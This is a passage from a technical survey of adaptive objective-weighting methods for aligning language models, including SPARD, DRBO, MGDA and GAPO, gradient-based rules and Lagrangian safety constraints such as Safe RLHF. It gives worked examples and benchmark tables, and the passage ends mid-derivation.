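The model DeepSeek-R1 gave a score from 0 to 5 for each of the eight objectives, which included correctness, fluency and level of detail. Compared with equal fixed weights, SPARD raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.46 to 50.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.17 to 63.69 for Qwen3-8B. Further runs tested the two components separately. The table gives averages calculated from the five benchmarks on which Zhi and colleagues report all four versions.

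| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no data reweighting | 55.95 | 67.00 |
| Adaptive objective weights only | 56.54 | 67.41 |
| Data reweighting only | 57.20 | 68.59 |
| Both | 57.96 | 68.93 |

Adapting the objective weights alone added 0.6 and 0.4 points. Reweighting the data alone, with equal objective weights, added 1.2 and 1.6, so most of SPARD's improvement comes from the data reweighting. Adaptive weights improved creative writing and chat, while data reweighting mainly improved instruction following and programming.

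On some tests, adaptation did not help. Qwen3-8B scored 51.01 on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, when only the data weights adapted and 49.49 when both sets of weights did, a difference of three questions out of 198. On WildBench, which is built from real user requests, full SPARD scored 55.29 and fixed weights 55.89. With a 32-billion-parameter model, SPARD scored lower than fixed weights on instruction following (80.59 against 81.70) and programming (55.75 against 56.25), but higher on science, creative writing and conversation. Averaged across the five benchmarks, its lead was 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters, 1.2 at 14 billion and 0.2 at 32 billion. Zhi and colleagues explain that the larger model had less left to learn in instruction following and programming. They do not report the spread across training seeds, so differences of this size could be chance.

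### Lagging and improving objectives compared directly

SAW and SPARD differ in too many ways for us to tell from their results which objectives should get more weight. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, tried both approaches within one method. They wanted to address what they call the bottleneck effect, in which the weakest metric limits a model's overall usefulness. One version of DRBO, "inverse", makes each weight inversely proportional to the objective's average score. The other, "delta", gives more weight to objectives whose average scores are rising. Both first standardize each objective's scores using the mean and standard deviation of 200 sampled rewards, so a low score means low for that objective.

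Both versions also add a bonus to the average of any objective that the algorithm has sampled less often. Chen and colleagues borrowed this bonus from bandit algorithms, which use it to make sure every option gets tried. But in the inverse version, a higher average leads to a lower weight, so the bonus reduces the weight of the less-sampled objectives it was supposed to promote.

In the first two tasks, models answered questions with citations and were rewarded for fluency, correctness and citation quality. The third covered eight online shopping skills, such as ranking products and translating their titles. All figures are averages over the objectives, and the fixed weights are equal.

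| Task | Model | Fixed | Inverse (lagging) | Delta (improving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual questions | Llama-2-7B | 46.11 | 47.11 | 47.56 |
| ASQA, factual questions | Llama-3-8B | 48.71 | 49.15 | 47.68 |
| ELI5, explanations | Llama-2-7B | 32.58 | 31.65 | 32.62 |
| ELI5, explanations | Llama-3-8B | 36.46 | 36.92 | 36.84 |
| Shopping skills | Llama-3-8B | 45.88 | 51.58 | 48.29 |
| Shopping skills | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.93 | 39.52 | 38.20 |
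| Shopping skills | Llama-3.2-1B | 34.67 | 36.31 | 34.00 |

The inverse version, which favours lagging objectives, beat fixed weights in six of the seven comparisons, and the delta version, which favours improving ones, did so in four. Chen and colleagues conclude from the citation tasks that the inverse version suits stronger models and the delta version weaker ones. In their shopping results, however, the two smallest models also did better with the inverse version.

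For the smallest model, every version in the table left the average below the 36.92 it scored before training. When Chen and colleagues doubled the preset importance of one skill, named entity recognition (picking out items such as brands or intended users in a query), the inverse version reached 39.27. This manual change added almost three points, whereas switching from fixed to inverse weights had added 1.6. On ASQA, they tried preset weights of 1 for fluency, 2 for correctness and 3 for citations. Under the delta version, fluency rose from 24.13 to 33.13 even though it now had the smallest weight. This large, unexpected rise suggests that fluency scores vary a lot between runs, so the one-point differences on this task are weak evidence for either version.

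### Weights drawn at random

Offline training on preference pairs produces no fresh responses to score, so an adaptive rule needs another statistic. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence. It is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the better and worse responses. For each objective, AMoPO adds that objective's score to the prompt, computes the probability the model gives each token of the two responses, and takes the mean and variance of these probabilities. It then draws a number for each objective from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and converts these numbers into positive weights that sum to one.

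On average, this favours objectives on which the model is already confident, which are not necessarily the ones that are lagging or improving. The preference is mild. For example, draws of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for three objectives give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The spread of the probabilities also makes the weights vary randomly from batch to batch.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on helpfulness, correctness and instruction following, and compared sampled weights with equal fixed weights. They reported results as win rates against answers from GPT-4.

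| Model size | AlpacaEval 2, fixed | AlpacaEval 2, sampled | Arena-Hard, fixed | Arena-Hard, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 57.6% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 64.4% |
| 14 billion | 63.6% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 32 billion | 65.3% | 69.3% | 88.4% | 92.0% |

The benefit is clear only for the largest model, the reverse of SPARD's pattern. Liu, Ruan and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at judging which direction to develop in. The comparison does not rule out that random variation in the weights, unrelated to confidence, might also help a large model. The 28.5 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract is over other training methods, and most of it would remain with fixed weights.

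### The same scores, opposite weights

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. The average for objective A has just risen from 0.60 to 0.70, while B's is stuck at 0.20, and both have a standard deviation of 0.10. SAW's ratios of standard deviation to average are 0.10/0.70 = 0.14 for A and 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 for B, so B receives 0.50/0.64, or about 0.78, of the weight. For SPARD, suppose these averages are its moving averages. The standard deviations haven't changed, so they cancel, and A's reliable gain is 0.10 while B's is zero. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 3, A's new weight is exp(0.3)/(exp(0.3) + 1), or about 0.57.

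| Rule | What raises a weight | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | Spread relative to the average | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | Distance from the top score | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| DVAO | Spread alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SPARD | Recent improvement | 0.57 | 0.43 |

How strongly each rule favors one objective depends partly on the scale of the scores. Adding 1 to every score cuts SAW's weight on B from 0.78 to 0.59, even though the responses are the same. Such a shift doesn't affect SPARD's weights, but multiplying the scores does. On a scale from 0 to 5, the same improvement in A would be 0.5 points, and A's weight would be 0.82.

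Giving B most of the weight makes sense if the model can learn B and a low score there does harm that a high score on A cannot offset, as when a model writes excellent code but ignores safety limits. It also helps if the spread in B's scores reflects real differences in quality, because training then has better responses to reinforce. The tool-calling run by He and colleagues fits this description. Its format reward was low and flat for the first few dozen steps, but the model could learn it.

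Favouring A is reasonable when B depends on A, as when a model must solve problems correctly before it can learn to explain its solutions well. It also suits a short training run in which B would improve too slowly to matter. The danger is that the rule reinforces itself. B gets less weight because it is not improving, and then has less chance to improve. SPARD's penalty slows this but does not reverse it. If the weights update at every step, the ratio between two weights depends on how much each objective has gained since the start. So if A stops improving at 0.70, it keeps its weight of 0.57 until B starts to improve. Zhi and colleagues want to move effort away from objectives that have reached a plateau, but their update does so only when another objective is gaining.

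The choice matters most if B cannot be learned, perhaps because the model is too small or because B's reward model gives almost random scores. SAW would keep B's weight at 0.78, and raise it to 0.82 if A's average reached 0.90 with the same spread. Most of the training signal would then be noise, which SAW was designed to prevent. Weighting by distance from the top score has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this distance may overstate how much the model can still improve, and they found that their method is sensitive to corrupted rewards. SPARD would waste less weight on B, which would keep about 0.23 even if A rose to 1.

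A developer often cannot tell whether an objective is impossible to learn or other objectives are holding it back. In Chen and colleagues' shopping experiment, named entity recognition seemed impossible to learn. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.39 on it before training, 9.42 after training with the inverse version and 12.24 with the delta version. When the researchers trained the model on that skill alone, it scored 29.28, so it could learn the skill, but its retrieval score fell from 38.64 to 27.39. The average and spread of rewards cannot identify such a conflict in advance, because they do not measure how an update that improves one objective will affect the others.

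## Weights computed from gradients

Gradients can reveal conflicts between objectives that do not show up in reward statistics. An objective's gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the objective's average score fastest. An algorithm can compare the gradients of two objectives to predict whether a step that helps one will hurt the other, and set the objectives' weights accordingly.

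### When two gradients conflict

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is g1 = (4, 0) for helpfulness and g2 = (−1, 1) for harmlessness. If training moves the parameters a small distance in some direction, each objective changes roughly in proportion to the dot product of its gradient with that direction (the sum of the products of matching entries). Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Here the dot product is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, so a small step along the helpfulness gradient makes the model less harmless.

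With equal fixed weights, training moves along the average of the two gradients, (1.5, 0.5). The dot product of this average with the helpfulness gradient is 6, and with the harmlessness gradient it is −1. Harmlessness gets worse despite having half the weight because the helpfulness gradient is almost three times as long. The conflict is only partial, since a step along (0.2, 1) would raise both objectives by the same amount, with a dot product of 0.8 for each.

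### The minimum-norm combination

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2012, finds a direction of this kind. It chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two objectives, with weight a on the first, the combination is

d = a g1 + (1 − a) g2

and its squared length is

|d|² = a² |g1|² + 2a(1 − a) g1·g2 + (1 − a)² |g2|²

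Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = (|g2|² − g1·g2) / |g1 − g2|²

If the result is not between 0 and 1, the algorithm uses whichever of the two is closer. In the example, a = (2 + 4)/26 = 0.23, so harmlessness gets a weight of 0.77. The combined gradient is (0.15, 0.77), and its dot product with each of the two gradients is 0.62.

The possible combinations of g1 and g2 form a line segment between the tips of the two gradients, and d, the shortest combination, is the point on it closest to the origin. Unless that point is at an end, d is perpendicular to the segment, so d·g1 = d·g2 = |d|², and both objectives improve at the same rate. If d has length zero, no small step improves both objectives, and the algorithm stops. The model's parameters are then at a Pareto stationary point. Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but so are some points that are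 not on it.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses of MGDA for language models. MGDA has no way to include a developer's or user's priorities, and the objective with the smallest gradient dominates the result. A small gradient often means the model has nearly finished learning that objective. If the harmlessness gradient shrank to (−0.1, 0.1), for instance, harmlessness would get 97.5 per cent of the weight, and helpfulness would hardly improve.

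### Rewarding influence

Lu and colleagues use gradients for a different purpose. They look for the weights that would most improve the plain sum of all the objectives after the next training step. A first-order approximation gives each objective i an influence score, the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all K gradients:

Ii = gi · (g1 + … + gK)

The score is high if the objective has a large gradient or if learning it also helps the others. The algorithm then updates each weight by multiplication:

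new wi = wi exp(ηIi/μ) / (w1 exp(ηI1/μ) + … + wK exp(ηIK/μ))

where η is a learning rate and μ limits how fast the weights move. In the example, the sum of the gradients is (3, 1), so helpfulness scores 12 and harmlessness −2. With η/μ at 0.05, equal weights become 0.67 and 0.33. MGDA gave helpfulness 0.23. Under the new weights harmlessness would fall faster than before, because the rule looks at the total and allows one objective to lose if another gains more.

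With many objectives, the rule also favours the majority. Suppose four gradients of length 1 point the same way and the harmlessness gradient, also of length 1, points 120 degrees away from them. Each of the four scores 3.5 and harmlessness scores −1, so its weight shrinks at every step. A developer who wants to protect harmlessness would need an additional safeguard.

The bound on the weights follows from the update. After T steps, the ratio of two weights is their starting ratio multiplied by the exponential of the accumulated difference in their influence scores. Lu and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, that the model's log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, and that no objective's gradient is longer than some constant C. They also assume that the step sizes η/μ never increase and add up to a finite total ℓ. The ratio then never exceeds its starting value times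 exp(2KC²ℓ). This rules out a collapse to zero but still allows large imbalances. With three objectives (K = 3) and both C and ℓ equal to 1, the ratio could grow to 403 times its starting value.

### Results on mathematics problems

In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of competition problems, with three pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy required the correct answer, conciseness was based on the response's length relative to the average of earlier responses, and clarity was based on step markers such as "first" and "second". The three fixed baselines gave accuracy a weight of 0.5, 0.334 or 0.25 and split the rest between the other two rewards. The figures below are accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the Pareto-best checkpoints of each run. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the average of the others.

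| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, accuracy-focused | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1,375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1,100 / 0.905 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
| Fixed, efficiency-focused | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

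With GRPO, the gradient-based rule matched the accuracy of the accuracy-focused baseline using 22 per cent fewer tokens. It also reached its best checkpoints sooner, after an average of 62.6 steps compared with 71.5. The reduction was 8.2 steps with RLOO and 1.3 with REINFORCE, and averaged 6.1 across the three algorithms.

The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy, whose weight kept rising. Lu and colleagues explain that the model learns brevity early, while accuracy is harder and needs continued learning. They also found that training on accuracy alone and on clarity alone changed the model in similar ways, but training on conciseness did not. When objectives agree in this way, the influence score raises their weights. Yet the answers became shorter than under any of the fixed weightings in the table, all of which gave conciseness more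 weight. The final weights alone therefore don't explain the shorter answers, and no baseline used them as fixed weights.

The derivation requires the total gradient to be an exact weighted sum of the separate gradients. Clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update, breaks this requirement, so Lu and colleagues set the limit so high that it had no effect. They report that training also went better without clipping. They used a decaying learning rate, as the bound on the weights requires.

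These settings matter for the comparison with fixed weights. In the paper's other set of experiments, which used ordinary clipping and a constant learning rate, the efficiency-focused GRPO baseline reached an accuracy of 0.837 at 650 tokens, with clarity of 0.970, almost identical to the gradient-based result. A fixed weighting could therefore do as well under ordinary training settings, and much of the advantage in the table may come from settings that suited the baselines poorly.

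The gains carried over to algebra problems, a database-programming task and three other models. They were smallest on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the objectives conflicted most, with shorter answers consistently less accurate. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models had already reached their limits in pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn every objective.

### Scaling the whole reward

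Lu and colleagues designed a second method for developers who already know their priorities. It leaves the chosen weights alone and multiplies the whole weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds to the best trade-offs found so far, measured on validation problems. The multiplier is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. Training therefore takes larger steps after progress and smaller ones otherwise, while the trade-off between objectives stays as the developer set it.

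With REINFORCE, the accuracy-focused version improved on its baseline in accuracy (0.805 against 0.789), length (827 tokens against 837) and clarity (0.988 against 0.977). The efficiency-focused version also improved on all three, but the balanced version lost accuracy and clarity. The method saved only 2.5 training steps with GRPO and needed slightly more with the other two algorithms.

Under the standard GRPO formula, the multiplier should have almost no effect, because it is the same for every response in a batch and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. But GRPO still used 82 fewer tokens than its baseline in the accuracy-focused setting and 81 more than its baseline in the efficiency-focused one, so differences of this size may be mostly chance. The gap between the gradient-based rule and its accuracy-focused baseline is larger, at 181 tokens, but a single run is not enough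 to rule out chance.

### Rescaling gradients before combining them

GAPO, Li and colleagues' method, corrects MGDA's bias toward small gradients. It divides each gradient by its length raised to the power p, where p is 1 or 2, and then finds the shortest combination of the rescaled gradients. Every objective still improves, but instead of improving at the same rate, the objectives improve in proportion to their gradients' lengths when p is 1 and their squared lengths when p is 2. The table applies this method to the two gradients in the example, with every step rescaled to length 1.

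| Rule | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | 3.79 | −0.63 |
| MGDA | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 2.22 | 0.28 |

With two objectives and p equal to 1, the two rescaled gradients have the same length, so their shortest combination is always an equal mix. GAPO then gives the same result as normalising the gradients and averaging them, which doesn't require the minimum-norm calculation.

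Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 83,000 preference pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores come from the reward models used in training.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
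| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Training on harmlessness alone produced a model that refused most prompts. MGDA raised the two scores by 5.0 and 4.2 points, close to the equal rates the theory predicts. GAPO did better on both. GPT-4o also rated GAPO highly on separate sets of prompts, with p = 1 clearly ahead of p = 2.

For a comparison with fixed weights, Li and colleagues used P-GAPO, a variant that normalises the gradients and then applies the user's weights. It usually beat a weighted sum of rewards when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, but the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Because P-GAPO's weights on the normalised gradients never change, its gains are stronger evidence for better gradient scaling than for adaptive priorities.

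*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) partly evens out the lengths of two gradients if they agree. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. In the example, this turns (4, 0) and (−1, 1) into (2, 2) and (0, 1), which add up to (2, 3). For two conflicting gradients, the sum always has the same direction as GAPO's update with p = 2. When one objective has priority, the method leaves that objective's gradient intact and removes only the opposing part of the other.

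With Qwen3-4B, ORPG averaged 5.59 on helpfulness and 6.90 on harmlessness over three training runs, against 5.17 and 6.44 for GDPO with fixed weights. These differences are many times the spread between runs. When Fang and colleagues tested the components separately, evening out the lengths of agreeing gradients contributed more than resolving conflicts between gradients. On mathematics, ORPG had the highest accuracy (66.7 per cent) of the methods compared, but its answers averaged 2,554 tokens, against 1,392 for the method with the shortest answers. Part of the accuracy gain may come instead from counting length only among correct answers, which also helped GDPO.

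### Keeping the user's weights

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* takes more care to preserve the user's priorities. The paper introduces RACO, which trains on preference pairs with a DPO loss for each objective. It starts from the gradient g0 that the user's fixed weights would give and adds a correction:

G = g0 + c |g0| Gp / |Gp|

Here Gp is a mix of the separate gradients with weights p, and c, which is below 1, limits the size of the correction. The method chooses p to raise the improvement of whichever objective would otherwise do worst. With equal user weights in the example, a correction with c at 0.4 changes the dot product for harmlessness from −1 to −0.1 and the one for helpfulness from 6 to 4.2, so a small c reduces the conflict but does not remove it. With c at 0.7, the dot products become 0.6 and 2.9.

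This much comes from an existing method, CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent). The new step clips the correction by capping each weight in p at the user's weight for that objective. Gradients in a large model are noisy, and when the user's weights are unequal, the correction can shift too far towards the objective the user cares about less. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's are 0.1 and 0.9. Clipping changes the correction's weights to 0.1 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from nine tenths to two thirds. If the correction puts all its weight on one objective, clipping changes nothing, because the formula rescales the mix to the same length.

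*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (RACO) proves that, with clipping, any point training converges to is both Pareto stationary and a stationary point of the user's own weighted loss. Ordinary training with fixed weights aims for the same kind of point. RACO therefore changes how training proceeds but not what it aims for, which answers the objection that adaptive weights replace the developer's judgement. The proof assumes smooth losses and a small enough step size.

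The experiments used Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 pairs, the better summary was longer, so the two objectives conflicted. The experiments measured progress by how strongly the model preferred the right summary under each objective. For a conflicting pair, any gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other, so both can rise only through the remaining pairs. With a quality weight of 0.8 on Llama-3.1-8B, a weighted DPO loss, AMoPO and RACO all improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Across five weightings, RACO had the best trade-offs on both Llama and Qwen3-4B. Clipping helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference at 0.5.

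Results on helpfulness and harmlessness were less consistent. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of the two rivals on four models, giving priority to harmlessness. When the helpfulness weight was 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53 to 77 per cent. At 0.5 it won five of the eight, with rates from 47 to 71 per cent. RACO also has a setting, c, that a plain weighted loss does not need, and its developers used values from 0.4 to 0.8 for different models.

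### Objectives that are hard to optimise

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) makes a fairness argument for adaptive weights. A model has limited capacity, and training divides it among objectives. Fixed weights, even equal ones, can favour objectives that are easy to learn, have more data or suit what the model already does, even if nobody chose to favour them. If those objectives reflect the values of a majority, the model learns the minority's values less well.

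The method divides each DPO gradient by its loss, finds the weights that give the shortest combination of the results, and applies those weights to the original gradients. When two objectives conflict, the one with the smaller ratio of gradient size to loss gets more weight. A high loss with a small gradient suggests that the model is still far from meeting the objective and is improving slowly. All DPO losses start at 0.69, so the weights initially match those of plain MGDA and differ only as the losses diverge.

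A test problem with two parameters shows why MGDA-Decoupled might help. Its two objectives have the same best point, but one of them has a steep, curved valley. Plain MGDA stalls at the bottom of the valley because that objective's gradient almost vanishes there, which leads MGDA to give the objective nearly all the weight. MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared best point in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA with normalised gradients and 1,201 for equal weights.

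However, applying the weights to the original gradients loses MGDA's guarantee. If the helpfulness loss in the running example is half the harmlessness loss, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the step has a dot product of −1.6 with the helpfulness gradient. The step therefore improves harmlessness but worsens helpfulness, which was further ahead.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small models on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and measured their net win rate (wins minus losses) against the best available response to each prompt. For Gemma-2-2b, MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall rate by 2.3 points, the only statistically significant gain among the methods tested. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it raised the rate by 4.7 points, compared with 4.1 for normalised gradients. Its lead over equal weights on the separate objectives was only 0.3 to 1.4 points, and the significance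 tests compared each method with the untrained starting model, not with equal weights. If the fairness argument is right, the weakest objective should benefit most, but the lowest of the four net win rates was 0.4 points higher than with equal weights for Gemma and 0.3 points higher for Qwen.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset is a weak test because its four objectives rarely conflict. A more serious problem is that noisy labels can also cause a high loss. If annotators' labels are wrong at random 30 per cent of the time, the lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.61. At that point the average gradient is zero but the loss is still high, so the rule gives the objective nearly all the weight when there is nothing left to learn. Difficulty is also a poor guide to importance. An objective can be hard to learn without deserving more of the model's capacity, and a minority's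 values can matter even when they are easy to learn.

### The cost of separate gradients

Ordinary GRPO computes a single gradient, but a rule based on separate gradients needs an extra pass through the model for each objective. In their tests of SAW, He and colleagues compared it with Lu and colleagues' gradient-based rule, which made each training step 159 to 189 per cent longer with two objectives. The increase was greater for the larger model, from 119 to 344 seconds per step. The rule beat equal fixed weights in five of the six comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.86 points.

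Memory is also a problem because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Li and colleagues therefore compute their weights from the last layer's gradients alone, and Lu and colleagues use only layers 10 to 25. These shortcuts weaken the guarantees, because two objectives can agree in one layer and conflict in another. The guarantees are fragile even without the shortcuts. As Fang and colleagues point out for their own method, the guarantees apply to the update direction before the optimiser changes it, usually by rescaling each parameter's update separately.

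Once the gradients are available, finding the weights takes little compute. With four objectives, Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that this computation was negligible next to the training pass. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) replaces the minimum-norm problem with one that has a direct formula, for use on large models. In Lu and colleagues' GRPO experiments, this method reached an accuracy of only 0.36, though they had to write their own version because the code was not public. The overhead of separate gradients is also easier to accept with DPO. If each objective has its own preference pairs, training has to process every set anyway, and keeping the gradients separate mainly takes more memory.

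For GRPO, the overhead is far larger than the time saved by taking fewer steps. At the rates He and colleagues measured, a gradient-based rule would have to finish in 35 to 39 per cent of the usual number of steps to break even on time, but Lu and colleagues' rule needed 88 per cent. Lu and colleagues' runs with three objectives averaged 24 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for the method that scales the whole reward. A developer could use the extra time to try another fixed weighting.

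## Treating safety as a constraint whose weight adjusts itself

In a weighted sum of helpfulness and harm, a large enough gain in helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Some researchers think this is the wrong way to treat safety. They want the most helpful model that keeps harm below a set limit. The weight on harm is then a means of enforcing the limit rather than a statement of priority. It only has to be high enough to do that, and an algorithm can find that level during training.

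### From a limit to a weight

Let r be the helpfulness score, c a score for harm (called the cost), b the limit, and f(π) the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The problem is to

maximise E[r] − f(π) subject to E[c] ≤ b

The standard method combines the goal and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − f(π) − λ(E[c] − b)

The Lagrange multiplier λ cannot be negative. Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the model exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the model stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the penalised helpfulness. The model that maximises L against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

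For any given λ, the model trains on r − λc, an ordinary weighted sum. Helpfulness has 1/(1 + λ) of the total weight and harm has λ/(1 + λ). The slope of L with respect to λ is b − E[c], so a small step downhill gives

new λ = max(0, λ + α(E[c] − b))

where α is a step size. The weight therefore rises during a violation and otherwise falls.

In the painkiller example, suppose harmlessness must average at least 0.6. Ignoring the penalty f, the best policy gives the exact figures (0.9 for helpfulness, 0.4 for harmlessness) 60 per cent of the time and the general warning (0.5 and 0.9) otherwise, for an average helpfulness of 0.74. The matching multiplier is 0.8, at which the two answers have equal weighted sums. This puts 0.56 of the weight on helpfulness, which is the switching point found earlier, without anyone having to guess it. The multiplier also shows how much helpfulness falls as the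 harmlessness requirement rises. Raising the requirement by 0.1 would lower average helpfulness by 0.08.

The method also adjusts for the arbitrary scale of reward scores. If the harm scores and the limit both doubled, the multiplier would halve and the best policy would stay the same.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) also credits Moskovitz and colleagues, who in 2023 used multipliers to stop a model from over-optimising parts of a combined reward.

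Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then to rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

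Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. A limit on the average cost needs a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks. They therefore also trained the cost model on the safety labels, so that it learned to score unsafe answers as positive and safe ones as negative.

They first wrote the limit as a cost of at most zero for every response. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead. They also updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

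new λ = λ exp(αλ(E[c] − b))

When α is 0.04 and λ is 1, an average cost two points over the limit raises λ by 8 per cent. If λ has fallen to 0.1, the same violation raises it by only 0.8 per cent, so λ recovers slowly once it has become small.

Training started from Alpaca-7B and ran for three rounds. In each round, the team collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model with PPO. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the team's evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The model's Elo scores, based on human ratings, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means beating the original model in about 89 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 80 per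 cent for harmlessness.

These gains come from the whole procedure. Each round also added new data and used the previous round's model as its reference, and either change could have helped even without a multiplier.

A more direct test compared the first round with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still preferred Safe RLHF's results. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same best policy as the constraint, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model gives each weight a single best policy. The experiment did not test that weight, so it shows that one adaptive run can beat a coarse search over seven fixed weights, but not that changing the weight during training caused the improvement.

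*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that also process images. Other later methods keep the limit but enforce it differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the model's parameters and instead balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

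### Multipliers inside GRPO

GRPO's normalisation can interfere with a multiplier. If the algorithm applies the multipliers to the raw scores, adds up the weighted scores and divides by the standard deviation of the total, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of every other score. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each score separately, as GDPO does, before applying the multipliers. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) does the same in its Lagrangian version of GRPO, one of several methods it compares.

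Girgis and colleagues state each limit as a rate of violations, such as 1 per cent, which is easier to understand than a score from a cost model. On grade-school mathematics problems, they rewarded short answers and set minimum rates for correctness, correct format and whole-number answers. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the average answer length in tokens.

| Model size | GDPO, fixed weights | GRPO, multipliers on raw scores | GRPO, multipliers after normalisation | PPO with multipliers |
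|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% (297) | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3 billion | 77.0% (330) | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7 billion | 76.8% (127) | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) | 89.1% (328) |

The smallest model gives the clearest comparison with fixed weights because its answers were about equally long under both methods. Its accuracy rose by eight points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more, but its answers were twice as long, so a smaller fixed weight on length might have had much the same effect.

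The same team trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, with limits of 1 per cent each on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Its overall score on real scenes was 0.774, against 0.623 for the best fixed weights. The multipliers moved the model towards the limits, but it missed all three on the test scenes. It stayed within the drivable area 92.8 per cent of the time, avoided at-fault collisions 95.7 per cent of the time and drove in the right direction 98.9 per cent of the time, against a target of 99 per cent for each.

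### Floors from preference pairs alone

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, set limits without reward or cost models. Their method, MOPO, works from a fixed set of preference pairs. It maximises how often the model's responses would win on a primary objective, subject to a minimum win rate, or floor, on each of the others. For one floor, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to

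exp((p + λq)/τ)

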